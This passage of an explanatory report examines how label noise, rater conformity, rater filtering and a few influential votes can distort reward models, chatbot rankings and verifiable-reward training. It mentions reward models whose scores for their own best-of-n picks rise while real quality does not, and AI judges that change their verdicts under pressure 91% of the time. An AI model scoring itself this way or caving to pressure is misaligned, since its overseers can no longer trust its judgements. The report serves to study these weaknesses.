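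The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners, the models still learned most of what they should. Reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal. Raters who conform are also likely to change their answers mainly on contested pairs, but they usually push the ratings toward the popular answer, whereas Wu reversed the labels regardless of which answer was popular. The experiment therefore shows that training is especially sensitive to errors on close calls, but it doesn't show that conformity would do the same damage.

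Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts. When half of the training labels were reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the damaged model's scores for its own choices rose as the number of candidates increased. A company that watched only those scores would think the answers were improving.

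Many of the original labels were already doubtful. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, though some of these may be sincere minority opinions. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected as their choice, and they didn't report 91% of these swaps. Many raters may therefore have no firm view to give up.

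### How much can a rater filter change?

Filtering out inconsistent raters can change the average rating even if nobody lies. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 100 people who had rated how harmful 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random groups of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

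The researchers then simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and calling it harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report in their headline figure that removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of verdicts, but this seems to combine two results. The detailed figures show 17 flips, or 11.3%, when they kept only the more consistent half of raters, and another 11 when they kept only the less consistent half. Removing inconsistent raters therefore probably flipped closer to 11% of verdicts.

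The figure would probably be lower on ordinary data, because Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose many borderline prompts for *PluriHarms*, the source of these ratings. The measure of consistency is also debatable. Prompts on the same theme ranged from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who carefully told them apart could look less consistent than one who rated them all similarly. An AI company that filters raters by agreement would remove a different group of people, but it could also change the verdict on close cases without correcting any dishonesty.

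### Can two votes change which model comes first?

Human votes also help companies judge finished models, and a few votes can change the rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, moved a version of GPT-4 from second to first place on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th.

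The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. The top two models were also close, and swapping them might make little difference to users. This is a different weakness from vote rigging, because the two votes may have been honest.

Rankings seem harder to change when the questions and raters are better. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the top model. Rankings based on AI judgements were not clearly harder to change than those based on human votes. Removing nine of 49,938 AI judgements (0.02%) changed the top model on Chatbot Arena, and removing 40 of 2,400 (1.7%) did so on MT-bench. A few strategic ratings could therefore decide a close contest between two versions of a chatbot, even if they would barely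 affect the training of either one.

### How much training still depends on human ratings?

Strategic rating probably has only a small effect on many of a model's abilities, because companies can collect several ratings of each pair, ask experts to check them, replace human raters with AI, or reward answers that a computer can verify. These methods work much better against mistakes than against conformity.

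If each rater is right 70% of the time and makes mistakes independently, a majority of five will be right 84% of the time. But taking a majority can also amplify the effect of conformity. In the 60% example, a majority of five honest raters would choose A 68% of the time. If half of the minority conforms, this rises to 94%. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that companies differ greatly in how they select raters and combine their judgements, and often don't explain why. Outsiders therefore can't assume that most pairs get several independent ratings.

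Experts are most useful for catching factual errors. On matters of taste, a company could ask people with nothing at stake to rate a sample of contested pairs. If these people split 60–40 and the ordinary raters split 80–20, the company could detect the difference four times out of five with about 80 ratings from each group. The comparison works only if the two groups have similar tastes.

AI judges have no income to protect, but they can also give in to pressure. Wu asked each of fifteen language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, to choose between two answers, then falsely told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine of the models almost always corrected the false statement. When Wu instead openly pressed the models to change their choice, the typical model did so 91% of the time. An AI judge trained on human ratings may also have learned the raters' habits, including any tendency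 to favour what reviewers like.

Some training needs no rater because a computer can check the answers, either by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or by running a program to see whether it works. Such training can also tolerate some errors in the checks. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), one model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 5% to 72% even when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, and to 76% when all the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error, and even 20% to 30% measurably reduced performance.

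AI companies, including OpenAI with Project Lily, still pay many people for judgements that a computer can't verify. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, says that workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The card for the later Claude Opus 5 also has a section on crowd workers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates the scale, although a chat isn't necessarily a rating and some of the work may have been testing.

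None of these sources gives the share of a model's training that depends on human ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this share may shrink as companies use more checkable rewards and AI-generated data, but they argue that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.
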